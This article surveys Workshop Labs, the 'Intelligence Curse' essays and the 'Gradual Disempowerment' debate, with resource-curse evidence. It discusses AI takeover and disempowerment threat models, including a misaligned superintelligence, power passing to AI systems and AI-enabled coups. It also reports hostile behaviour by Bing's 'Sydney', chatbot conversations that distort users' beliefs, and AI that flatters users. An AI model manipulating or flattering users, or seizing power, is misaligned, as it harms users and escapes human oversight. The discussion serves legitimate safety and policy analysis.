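# Workshop Labs and the gradual disempowerment debate: allies, critics and replies

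## What was Workshop Labs, and why was it founded?

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine founded the startup Workshop Labs in 2025 to build AI models that belong to individual people. Each model was meant to learn from one person's emails and documents, keep that material private and work toward that person's goals. In April 2026 the company joined Thinking Machines Lab, a larger developer founded in early 2025 by Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer of OpenAI.

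The company grew out of a set of essays by Drago and Laine. They argued that states and companies would lose their reasons to invest in ordinary people once those people's labour was made unnecessary by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all human cognitive work. This worry is part of a wider debate about "gradual disempowerment", the possibility that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit, without a sudden AI takeover.

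Both founders came from AI safety circles. According to the biographies published with their essays, Drago studied history and politics at Oxford and led work on AI governance and economics at BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety. Laine suspended a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford and was lead author of the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests language models' knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. OpenAI has used the dataset to examine models before release.

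### The essays and their argument

Laine wrote first, in a December 2024 essay about capital after AGI. His argument rested on what economists call factors of production: the labour, land, machines and money that go into making things. At present, a rich person or a government that wants something done has to find talented people, persuade them and pay them, which gives those people some power of their own. Labour-replacing AI, which does a person's job instead of making the person better at it, would let the rich and governments buy the work directly. Laine concluded that existing wealth would matter more after AGI, and that people without it would find it harder to rise.

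Drago's essay "The Intelligence Curse" followed in January 2025 and added a comparison with oil states. In April 2025 the two authors combined these ideas in a longer series, also called *The Intelligence Curse*, which begins with the first job losses and ends with a programme of remedies.

Drago and Laine predict that automation will empty companies from the bottom up, which they call "pyramid replacement". They expect employers to stop hiring for entry-level jobs first, because junior work is the easiest to automate and not hiring is less painful than firing. In their account, experienced staff and then managers will lose their jobs too as AI improves, and output across the economy will come to depend less on human skill and more on chips, energy, land and the money to buy them.

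Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten an organisation's hold on power, through votes or revolt. A state that depends on taxing its citizens gains when they become more productive, so it builds schools, roads and reliable courts. A technology company that needs scarce engineers pays them well and gives them free meals and laundry. If AI earns the revenue instead, spending on schools and salaries no longer pays for itself, and the people who used to benefit have less to bargain with. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse.

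In the last step, the social contract breaks. This is the unwritten exchange in which citizens supply work and taxes and receive services, rights and a say in government. Most people would then depend, at best, on the charity of whoever controls the AI. The authors accept that people may still want human waiters and teachers, but they argue that the state would have no financial reason left to fund schools. They also think the economy could keep running without most people as customers, because firms could sell land, energy, computing power and robots to one another and to governments. Production could serve the aims of those who already hold resources, such as territory, pleasure or a colony on Mars.

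### What the authors take from the resource curse

Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists and political scientists call the resource curse. One explanation is that a rentier state, which lives mainly on resource income rather than taxes on its citizens' work, gains little revenue from a better-educated population. It needs enough roads and workers to get the oil to the port, but further spending on people brings no return. *The Intelligence Curse* points to the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion in untapped minerals and where about 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But outcomes differ a great deal between resource-rich countries. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, compare Oman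 with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 a head between 1995 and 2014, and both had lived under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to fear, arguing that rulers spend on welfare when they believe their survival depends on it.

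Drago and Laine's comparison of AI to oil relies only on the incentive this literature describes, though they acknowledge that the resource curse has many causes. They argue that AGI resembles oil because it takes immense capital to obtain, because a few labs, states and suppliers will probably control it, and because its owners can collect rents without relying on the public for revenue.

They also expect the AI version to be worse. An oil state still needs people to run the wells, the ministries and the army. Its oil will also run out eventually, which gives it a reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do. AI could take over the ministries and the army as well, and it would not run out as oil does.

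The essays give a rough test for whether this is happening. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies and their suppliers grow to shares like these, the authors say, the curse is taking hold. The test measures a government's exposure to the incentive but not how its citizens fare, since Norway is also the authors' main example of a country that escaped the curse.

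Norway escaped because it was already a stable democracy with a competent and fairly honest civil service when it found oil. Its sovereign wealth fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each inhabitant. The other way out Drago and Laine accept is diversification, which makes the state depend on its people's work again. They put little trust in Oman's route, where rulers made concessions because they feared revolt. Rulers can withdraw concessions, and AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could make an uprising hopeless.

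### Avert, diffuse, democratise

*The Intelligence Curse* proposes a three-part remedy, which Drago and Laine worked out backwards from the society they want. The first part is democratic institutions strong enough to share out what AI produces. Institutions alone will not stay stable, the paper argues, if people have already lost their economic power, so the second part is to spread AI widely, in forms that keep people useful. Spreading it puts dangerous abilities into more hands, and a catastrophe would give governments a reason to lock the technology down, which Drago and Laine regard as the most likely trigger of the curse. The third part is therefore to prevent such catastrophes.

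The first part is therefore to avert catastrophes by technical means instead of central control. The proposed measures are screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, killing airborne germs with ultraviolet light in ventilation systems, and using AI to help rewrite old and insecure software. Much of this follows Vitalik Buterin's proposal for defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which favours technologies that protect over those that attack. The authors want governments to fund such work on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. They oppose a single national AGI project and a world body with power to decide who may train a model, because either would leave one authority in charge of both the technology and the means of production.

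Diffusion, the second part, has two phases. In the near term, developers should build tools that make workers more productive, so that people keep earning, learning and acquiring a stake in the AI economy while they still can. Drago and Laine wrote in 2025 that they expected people working with AI to outperform AI alone for at least a few years, and thought well-chosen technology could lengthen that period. They did not present this advantage as permanent.

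For the longer term, they proposed aligning each AI system closely to one user. Developers usually try to align a model with human values in general or, more often in practice, with a policy the company has written. A user-aligned model would instead carry one person's judgement, taste and working knowledge, and act in the economy on that person's behalf. Its owner would receive the earnings and pay income tax on them. If the proposal worked, governments would once more draw revenue from a broad population, and so would have a reason to care how that population was doing.

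The third part is democratising institutions. It includes campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws, and faster courts and legislatures, since an executive equipped with AI could otherwise act faster than both. Drago and Laine also suggest that governments prepare a public fund that would hold stakes in highly automated companies and pay part of its returns directly to citizens. Some of the tools overlap with diffusion. A model with detailed information about one citizen's views could also be used to inform policymakers of those views, an idea Drago and Laine credit to Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their co-authors on the paper "Gradual Disempowerment".

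### The company and its product

Workshop Labs worked on diffusion. It was a public benefit corporation, an American type of company that can seek profit but whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. Drago and Laine describe that purpose as keeping people integral to the economy. Each customer would teach their skills to a personal AI that answered to nobody else, and would be able to check that it kept their data private. Most of this was already in the essays' list of technologies to build, which included easy customisation of models, personal control of data, cheap open models, and methods for running private work in someone else's data centre. Drago argued again for open-source AI and user control of data in *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution.

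The plan was possible because a language model's behaviour comes from its parameters, or weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts, and because fine-tuning can shift those numbers to suit a task or a person. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller body of material. A written instruction, or prompt, leaves the weights unchanged. *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, a mission essay Thinking Machines published in July 2026, argues that when a user relies on prompts, "surface properties change while the deeper habits remain". Thinking Machines sells fine-tuning and so has an interest in the claim, but the claim explains why a company with Workshop Labs' aims would want to train a model for each customer rather than just write a long prompt.

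The second idea is the open-weight model, whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and adapt. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers, so customers can change them only as far as the developer allows. In July 2025 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open-weight model with one trillion parameters. AIwire's *China's Moonshot AI Releases Trillion Parameter Model Kimi K2* (2025) noted that it was among the largest available. Kimi K2 is a "mixture of experts", which means its parameters are divided into many sub-networks, or experts, and it uses only about 32 billion parameters for any given piece of text. It therefore needs less computation to run than its size suggests, but all one trillion parameters still have to fit in memory, which makes fine-tuning awkward.

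Workshop Labs wrote its own training software. A team member who posts on the forum Hacker News as addiefoote8 said that the standard open-source tools had proved messy for Kimi K2 Thinking, a later version of the model that reasons at length before it answers. The team started with an existing open-source training system, added support for Kimi and checked the results against Moonshot's own service. The first method for dividing the work among chips suited this kind of model poorly, so the engineers added expert parallelism, which places different experts on different chips. With that and further changes, training speed on one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips rose from 125 tokens (words or parts of words) a second to 6,660. This would cut the time for one pass through ten million tokens of someone's writing from about 22 hours to 25 minutes.

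The roughly fiftyfold gain is measured against the team's own first version, so it does not show how far ahead of competitors the company was. addiefoote8 asserted that the code was cheaper per token than anything on the market, including Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service, Tinker, but the post gave no prices. The team planned to release the code publicly within a week or two, after testing whether cheap training on small clusters would make it much easier to misuse biology. Drago wrote in the same thread that they expected it would not. The essays also put safety tests before diffusion.

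Workshop Labs had a product for ordinary users called Garden, which it advertised as "AI that makes you irreplaceable". Users connected their emails, documents and calendar, and the company trained a model to pick up each person's voice, style and areas of knowledge. New messages and appointments kept the model current. It was meant to bring up things the user ought to be thinking about. The advertisement promised complete privacy but did not explain how. The essays had pointed to confidential computing, which uses special hardware so that customers can verify how a data centre protects their data while it is in use. Privacy also mattered to the economic plan, because a company that could read what its customers taught their models could use that knowledge to replace them.

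### The move to Thinking Machines Lab

News that Thinking Machines had acquired Workshop Labs came out on 13 April 2026. Blockchain.News' *Thinking Machines acquires Workshop Labs* (2026) links the news to a post on X by Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of PyTorch, software used in much AI research. The article is a poor guide to anything but the date, because it mistakes Thinking Machines for a data-analytics firm founded in 2015.

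Its headline uses the word "acquires", but it is unclear whether that is accurate. Drago and Laine write only that Workshop Labs "joined" Thinking Machines, which could mean either that Thinking Machines bought the whole company or that it hired the staff and took over the technology. The companies did not disclose the terms. Thinking Machines could certainly use new staff. In January, Fortune (2026) had reported that young labs like it were struggling to match the cash that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were offering researchers.

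Both founders moved to Thinking Machines. MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, lists Drago as a member of technical staff there in its profile *Luke Drago*, and gives Laine the same title. Thinking Machines' mission essay cites their work *The Intelligence Curse* when it warns that powerful actors who need nothing from people lose their reason to care about them. On 15 July 2026 Thinking Machines released its first open-weight model, which the company's *Inkling* (2026) describes as having 975 billion parameters, and offered it to customers for fine-tuning on Tinker.

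## How do the founders' ideas compare with gradual disempowerment and defensive acceleration?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) came out in January 2025, the same month as Drago's first essay on the intelligence curse, and raised a similar fear. It argued that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI system ever rebelled or made a sudden leap in ability. Companies, governments and individuals would each hand work to machines that did it better or more cheaply, and together they could give up so much control that nobody could take it back.

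AI researchers usually call an AI system aligned if it pursues the goals its designers intended. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to economies, cultures and states, which they call aligned to the extent that these give people what they want. They think these systems are fairly well aligned today, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this dependence, which is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

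### How people could lose influence

The economic part of the argument starts from the US economy, where consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee, which reaches the customer because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money and the customer has earned some too.

If AI does the work, most of that money stops going to workers. Firms would find it hard to avoid replacing people, because a competitor could copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing power and run it day and night without paying a minimum wage or social security contributions. People might also stop learning skills that they expected machines to acquire, and so be replaced sooner. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on shares or state payments but make fewer and fewer of the economy's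 decisions. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

In this account, culture is a competition between ideas and habits that spread from person to person. An ideology that ruins the communities holding it tends to disappear with them, which has limited how destructive ideologies could become. AI systems that write, recommend and read material could sustain such an ideology without healthy human communities. Kulveit and colleagues see an early sign of this in Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but Kulveit and colleagues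 think the pattern spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

"Gradual Disempowerment" makes the same comparison with oil-funded rentier states as Drago and Laine, but focuses more on the people who carry out a government's orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can use discretion when they apply a harsh rule. A government that automated these jobs would no longer face that check. Laws that AI systems drafted and interpreted might also become too complicated for citizens to follow without an AI of their own.

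Kulveit and colleagues argue that power in one of these systems can damage another just as easily as correct it. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape both legislation and public attitudes. A government could try to correct the economy by taxing AI companies and paying the proceeds to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say this would restore people's incomes but leave them with less political leverage, because they would depend on the state while the state no longer depended on their taxes.

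### Publication and later research

The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, published an eleven-page version in July 2025 as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Position papers argue for a view and don't have to report experiments. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that the remaining work includes measuring the loss of human influence.

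Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, took a step in that direction in January 2026 with researchers from Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could give users false beliefs, take over their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not establish why.

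Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This somewhat supports the worry that consumer choice will not protect people, since users approved of conversations that might harm them. Individual conversations are much weaker evidence about who controls an economy or a state. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI could connect the two. If such teams outcompete people working alone, and the people in them act less and less on their own judgement, important work could drift away from human values well before AI works on its own.

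Other researchers have taken up single parts of the argument. *Memetic Capture* (2026) develops the cultural part and adds that AI companions, mentors and debating partners could replace the people with whom we work out what to believe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) covers mainly the economic part, in a flowchart that starts with wide use of AI and ends with people who cannot afford to live. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the rentier-state comparison to argue that governments should tax AI now, while they still have a reason to. It also states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's steep fall in child mortality.

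The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the scenario leaves out resistance. He points out that every feedback loop in the paper makes matters worse, as if societies would never organise against catastrophe. He argues that people respond to what they believe is coming, just as a rumour of insolvency can cause a run on a healthy bank. Fear of AGI could therefore set off a political upheaval before AGI exists, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

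The charge is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they answer that AI companies would use their growing wealth to sway governments and public opinion. But they assert that this pressure would usually win, without comparing it to past cases in which the public stopped or redirected a technology. Jedlička's argument makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but he does not show that resistance would succeed either.

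### How the intelligence curse differs

Laine distinguished the two ideas in a comment on *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, a forum post that treated them together. He called gradual disempowerment the broader category because it includes subtle ways in which culture could stop serving people, while the intelligence curse covers what follows from economic incentives, political power and military force. He also counted AI-enabled coups, which the researcher Tom Davidson has studied, as the most sudden and dramatic form the curse could take. Kulveit and colleagues define their scenario in contrast to sudden takeovers, so each idea includes some cases that the other leaves out.

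Both accounts begin with human labour losing its value, but they explain the resulting harm differently. Drago and Laine predict that rulers and employers will neglect people when they have nothing to gain by investing in them. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, harm occurs even when leaders mean well. A company that keeps people in charge loses business to one that does not, and a minister relies on AI advice that nobody in the ministry can check.

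The essays say little about culture. In the forum discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, Laine wrote that the series "neglects the culture / info environment / memetics side" and referred readers to the culture section of "Gradual Disempowerment". On this subject, the essays mainly offer a short list of tools, such as fact-checking by large groups of users and AI that fetches material from social media so that its user can avoid the addictive parts.

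This omission matters for a company that trains models to write in a customer's voice. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, some Claude users sent personal messages that the AI had drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A personal model might protect its owner's income while doing more and more of the owner's thinking. Closer imitation might reduce the problem, or it might just make the substitution harder to notice.

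The two accounts also differ over who would lose power. Drago and Laine mostly describe power concentration, in which the owners of AI and heads of state gain at everyone else's expense. Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power could pass to AI systems, leaving executives and politicians in office with little real control. Laine was answering a forum post whose author doubted that these pressures would disempower all humans but found it quite plausible that power would concentrate in a smaller group. Laine thought it plausible that everyone would lose power, and more plausible that the vast majority would.

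Their remedies have more in common. Both groups want to stop AI systems from owning assets, speed up democratic institutions and develop AI delegates that speak for individuals, although Kulveit has since argued that individual representatives would not solve gradual disempowerment. Drago and Laine present their programme as a roadmap and rely heavily on technology that keeps people earning, whereas Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan". They regard legal limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because banning a profitable use gives companies a reason to evade the ban and gives an advantage to countries without one. For a lasting answer, they call for basic research into how a whole society of people and AI systems could keep serving people.

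Drago and Laine thank Duvenaud for reviewing early drafts, and their introduction links to the "Gradual Disempowerment" website. Duvenaud also helped suggest the wording of one of their aims, prolonging the period in which powerful actors need people. The similarity between the two groups' arguments is therefore weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed d/acc in a 2023 essay on techno-optimism and developed it in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, the last of which means speeding up some technologies more than others. Buterin wants to strengthen defence without handing more power to a central authority. He thinks the two aims depend on each other, because free and decentralised societies have a better chance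 of surviving where defence is easy. When attack is easy, he argues, there is a constant risk that someone will pose as the public's protector and then stay in charge for good.

Buterin illustrates the idea with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Most people already rely on filtered indoor air, a software update lets pocket testers detect the new virus, and any modern medical facility can soon make the vaccine from open-source instructions. About 60% of people wear masks when their tester detects the virus nearby and stay at home when they test positive. The outbreak is over within two months.

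Drago and Laine took up d/acc largely because defensive technology would weaken the case for putting AI under one authority. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they say the events most likely to prompt that step are a large terrorist attack using AI and an attempt by a rogue AI to cause mass casualties. They also cite historical work suggesting that governments tend to keep the powers they acquire in a crisis. Drago and Laine argue that spreading AI widely is also a form of defense, because it would be harder for a rogue system to seize power if many others had capable AI too, unless AI can improve itself extremely fast.

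Drago and Laine are less willing than Buterin to consider a pause, which they list among the measures that require a dangerous concentration of power. If liability laws proved too weak, Buterin would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. In one version, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an authorisation every week. The signatures would apply to all such chips at once, so no government could easily exempt its own. This answers part of Drago and Laine's objection, but it still gives three organisations a veto over most of the world's AI.

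The larger difference is what each proposal is meant to protect. D/acc succeeds if it makes it harder for attackers to do harm, whether or not people keep their jobs. Workshop Labs could succeed only if its customers' skills kept their economic value, and a model that helps an accountant win clients does nothing to stop a virus. Buterin's 2042 story includes a personal AI that runs on its owner's device, but its purpose is to recommend restaurants with clean air. His longer-term plan for people is to build AI as tools first and then link human minds and machines more and more closely. This is meant to keep people in control and has little to do with wages.

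Buterin's later essay, "Balance of power", is closer to the founders' concerns. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies*, the essay warns against concentrated power in states, companies and uncontrolled civil society. Buterin proposes adversarial interoperability, which means making products that work with a dominant company's platform without its permission. He has made no known public comment on *The Intelligence Curse* or Workshop Labs, so the founders' use of his ideas is not evidence that he supports theirs.

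### Other arguments for personal models

A worry about large AI providers led the machine learning researcher Colin Raffel to a plan much like the company's. *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step* (Raffel, 2025) proposes that people run open-weight models on their own computers. The post is dated June 2025 but mentions the Thinking Machines acquisition, so Raffel must have written or revised it later. He concedes that a local model alone would give an employer no reason to keep a worker whom a cheaper AI could replace. He therefore wants each person to have a model that has learned their voice, tastes and preferences, so that an employer who wanted the "Colin model" would have to hire Colin.

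That only works if nobody can steal the model, as Raffel acknowledges, and if employers value what is particular to Colin. A novelist's style might qualify, but much routine office work would not. Raffel describes the idea as roughly Workshop Labs' original mission and says he does not know whether the team still pursues it.

In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern Branwen (2026), a pseudonymous writer on AI, proposes a more ambitious design: a model that imitates one person's values and personality closely enough to act as that person would. It would keep training on new material as it worked, and it would ask its owner the questions likely to teach it the most. The owner would decide what was worth doing and leave most of the work to the model. Gwern also hopes that a model with a settled identity would be harder to trick than a general chatbot, since it would treat a hostile instruction much as its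 owner treats a scam email. This is still speculation, though in the summer of 2026 Gwern was working on a first prototype, using about a gigabyte of his own writing and chat logs.

Gwern and Raffel disagree about where such a model should run. Gwern thinks most people will never want to maintain their own servers and prefers tamper-proof machines in a data centre, which would initially cost more than $1,000 a month. Workshop Labs' plan for verifiable privacy was closer to Gwern's proposal, but its economic aim was closer to Raffel's. Gwern complains that Thinking Machines and Workshop Labs "seem focused on simple business use-cases". He is criticising possible competitors, since he has founded a startup to build guardian angels. His remark also does not fit Garden, which Workshop Labs offered to ordinary users.

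Gwern aims to make a writer a hundred times more productive because he thinks anything less would soon fall behind, and he expects even that to be enough only "for a while".

### Citizens' assemblies

In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, Antoine Vergne offers a friendlier criticism of the founders' plans for democracy. He accepts their diagnosis and likes their remedy, but argues that they rely too much on elections and existing legislatures, which are slow and exposed to lobbying. He recommends citizens' assemblies, whose members are ordinary people chosen by lot. Separate panels could deal with AI safety, the economic transition and citizens' rights, and another would settle conflicts between them.

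Vergne's main example is France's climate convention of 2019–20, in which 150 citizens met over seven long weekends and produced 149 proposals. He says more than 60% of them are now part of French policy. Selecting members at random makes it harder for a lobbyist to cultivate them in advance, and the essays propose no equivalent. They propose new ways for politicians to learn what citizens think, but politicians would still make the decisions.

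The French case also shows a limit, since the government remained free to choose which proposals to adopt. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work could easily ignore an assembly that can only advise. Binding powers would help with that, but not with the cultural problem that Kulveit and colleagues raise, which is that giving citizens more control over the state also gives more influence to whatever has shaped their opinions.

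## Does AI really remove the incentive to invest in people?

Drago and Laine's argument in *The Intelligence Curse* depends on an analogy with oil, which readers challenged as soon as the series came out. One commenter in the forum discussion rejected the standard account of the resource curse, writing that Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove that good institutions saved Norway.

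Drago answered by citing three scholars who trace the problem to where a state gets its money. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl argued in 1997 that a state's sources of revenue shape what it can do, so oil exporters come to resemble one another unless they built strong institutions before the oil arrived. The historian Frederick Cooper described a "spigot economy", in which oil needs few workers and whoever controls the tap collects the rent. The sociologist Miguel Centeno compared Latin America with Western Europe, where costly wars pushed rulers to build tax administrations. Peru sold guano instead, and by 1900 nitrates and iodine supplied half of Chile's state revenue, so neither government had to raise much money from its own people.

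These works explain how the incentive could damage a state, but not how often it does. Karl's evidence is also mixed. Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that she credited oil with making Venezuela's decades of stable democracy possible.

### What political scientists have found

Smith and Waldner reviewed several dozen studies of whether oil harms democracy. Most report that it does, but some credible ones find no effect, an effect only under certain conditions, or a benefit. Mexico and Indonesia, both major oil producers, became democracies at the end of the last century. Smith and Waldner think any political curse exists mainly in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Even there, they argue, the evidence disappears after a correction for survivorship bias, the error of studying only the small oil states that lasted.

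Michael Ross, whose 2001 work started much of the statistical research, interprets the evidence differently. In a review of the field, Ross (2015) found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) tracked 36 countries after their oil production peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their scores on a standard index of democracy had risen by an average of about 9 percentage points relative to the general trend among oil producers.

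The rise was about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980, and smaller and statistically uncertain in those that peaked earlier. This fits the idea that revenue matters, because many governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s and began to collect money that had gone to foreign companies. Andersen and colleagues are cautious about cause and effect, since other events could have coincided with the peaks.

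Institutions seem to decide much of the outcome. Masi, Savoia and Sen (2024), in *Is there a fiscal resource curse?*, studied 62 developing countries between 1995 and 2015. Resources concentrated in a few places, such as oil wells and mines, were associated with a weaker ability to collect other taxes, except in countries where parliaments, courts or other bodies could restrain the executive. A handful of data centres and AI companies would resemble an oil field more than scattered farmland in this respect, so the finding supports both the founders' worry and their emphasis on institutions.

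Guyana is a harder case for them. ExxonMobil found vast oil deposits off its coast in 2015, and oil now supplies over 37% of government revenue. In 2020 the ruling party lost an election and refused to leave office for five months. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll (2026) studied Guyana because the theory should hold there if it holds anywhere. From 11 interviews, official records and measures of democracy, they concluded that the trouble came from ethnic polarisation, winner-take-all politics and parties with little commitment to democracy. Guyana had all three before the oil. But the boom is recent, and slow damage to schools or tax offices would take longer to appear.

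The most useful test of the AI analogy may be a comparison within one country, because it holds national history and institutions fixed. *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance* (Martínez, 2016) compares Colombian municipalities with different sources of revenue. Property tax revenue rose when officials updated the land register, while oil royalties moved with the world price. An extra peso of tax improved education, health and water services more than an extra peso of royalties, although the law reserved royalties for such services. Martínez suggests that voters watch public money less closely when it doesn't come from their own taxes.

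That mechanism differs from the one in the essays, where rulers neglect people who bring in no revenue. It might be weaker after AGI, since citizens who lived on payments from AI companies would have good reason to watch where the money went. Overall, the research supports the view that there is a risk and that it depends heavily on institutions, and Drago and Laine already cite work supporting this. Masi and Ricciuti, in *Oil discoveries and democracy*, find that the political effect of oil differs between countries. The evidence does not justify treating neglect as the normal result of resource wealth. It also cannot show what would happen to a state that needed almost nobody's labour, because no oil state has been in that position.

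AI also differs from oil in that an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of rivals who may sell something better for less, whereas the owner of an oil field can leave it untouched. Competition could leave AI developers with small profits. But the money would then go to customers or to the owners of chips, energy and land, and a government could still draw most of its revenue from sources other than work.

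### Would something else happen first?

Another commenter in the same discussion thought the essays put too much weight on slow economic forces. The commenter argued that if people lose control for reasons other than misaligned AI, the more likely causes are coups, propaganda and lobbying, which might need quite different remedies.

Laine conceded that selection pressure, the tendency of organisations that respond to an incentive to displace those that don't, often works slowly, but he gave three reasons why it might speed up. Selection happens faster when everything else does. Its effects can also build up unnoticed and then appear in a crisis, as when the World Wars quickly changed how industrial states were organised. And leaders who understand the incentives can respond to them without first learning from competitors, especially if AI makes them better planners.

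The commenter replied that all three reasons apply at least as well to coups, propaganda and lobbying. Laine's better answer is that coups and lobbying become easier once people have lost their economic role, which would make the loss of work a cause of the faster dangers. But a coup may not need a fully automated economy. An army of loyal machines could be enough, and could exist while most people still had jobs. Laine's reply gives a reason to work on economic power as well as coups, but does not show that economic power should come first.

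One commenter raised a more drastic objection, arguing that by the time AI could do every job, it would already be dangerous because it could also do the jobs that produce weapons. The commenter expected developers to go on to build superintelligence without understanding it, lose control of it and get everyone killed, and so had "trouble worrying about job replacement".

Laine agreed that such an AI would be dangerous. He wrote that if misaligned superintelligence killed everyone in 2027, the intelligence curse would never happen. If that didn't happen, people could still face a coup, or war between rival states with increasingly dangerous AI and little reason to spare civilians. He thought it would reflect badly on humanity if nobody had worked on those possibilities. This is a reason for some people to work on the subject, but it doesn't establish how likely each outcome is.

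### A falling labour share

Several arguments about life after AGI conflate how much people earn, how much the state needs their work, and who owns the machines. A simple example separates them. Suppose output grows from 100 to 1,000, the labour share (the fraction of income paid for human work) falls from 60% to 6%, and the government taxes all income at a flat 30%.

| | Before AGI | After AGI |
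|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Labour share | 60% | 6% |
| Total wages | 60 | 60 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 940 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 300 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 18 |
| Wages' share of revenue | 60% | 6% |

Workers as a group earn the same as before, so nobody has to be poorer if prices stay the same. But the government now gets 94% of its revenue from capital. A general strike in the old economy would have stopped the factories and cost the government most of its revenue, whereas in the new one the machines would keep running and the government would lose at most 6%.

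The incentive to invest in people, by contrast, need not change. If better schools would raise all wages by a tenth, the treasury would gain 1.8 in either economy. A government that cared only about revenue would have the same financial reason to build them as before, as long as they cost the same and still raised wages. It might give schools lower priority if a data centre offered a better return. But the return on schooling disappears only if AI makes education useless for earning a living or drives wages close to zero. Drago and Laine tend to treat the loss of leverage and the loss of investment as one event, but in this example people lose their leverage first.

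The table also does not show who owns the capital. In a country of 100 people with equal holdings, each would receive 9.4 from capital on top of an average wage of 0.6. If one person owned all the capital, the other 99 would have only their wages. The treasury would collect 300 in either case.

### Who would hold the wealth?

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes criticizing the "Gradual Disempowerment" paper, starts with ownership. Davidson accepts that people would stop earning wages but denies that humanity would therefore lose its economic power, because some people would still own capital and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, companies can quickly run more copies, and competition pushes each copy's pay down toward the cost of running it. If AI systems somehow earned more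 than that, governments could tax their income at over 50% and give the money to people.

Davidson extends the argument to culture and the state. People with money would still choose what to consume, even if AI produces most of what they read and watch. In politics, he asks how the few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and AI companies could all lose control. If their AI is aligned, they can ask it for truthful advice and learn that they are heading for disaster. They would also be few enough to strike a deal. He guesses that if technical alignment is solved, everyone being disempowered is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

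Davidson also tries to make the strongest case against his own view. In it, hundreds of companies adapt AI for different customers, many of whom prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who hand more control to AI get ahead of their neighbours and adopt beliefs that justify it. Cautious investors keep their wealth for a while but become a shrinking minority. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected, though it still requires AI that is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power.

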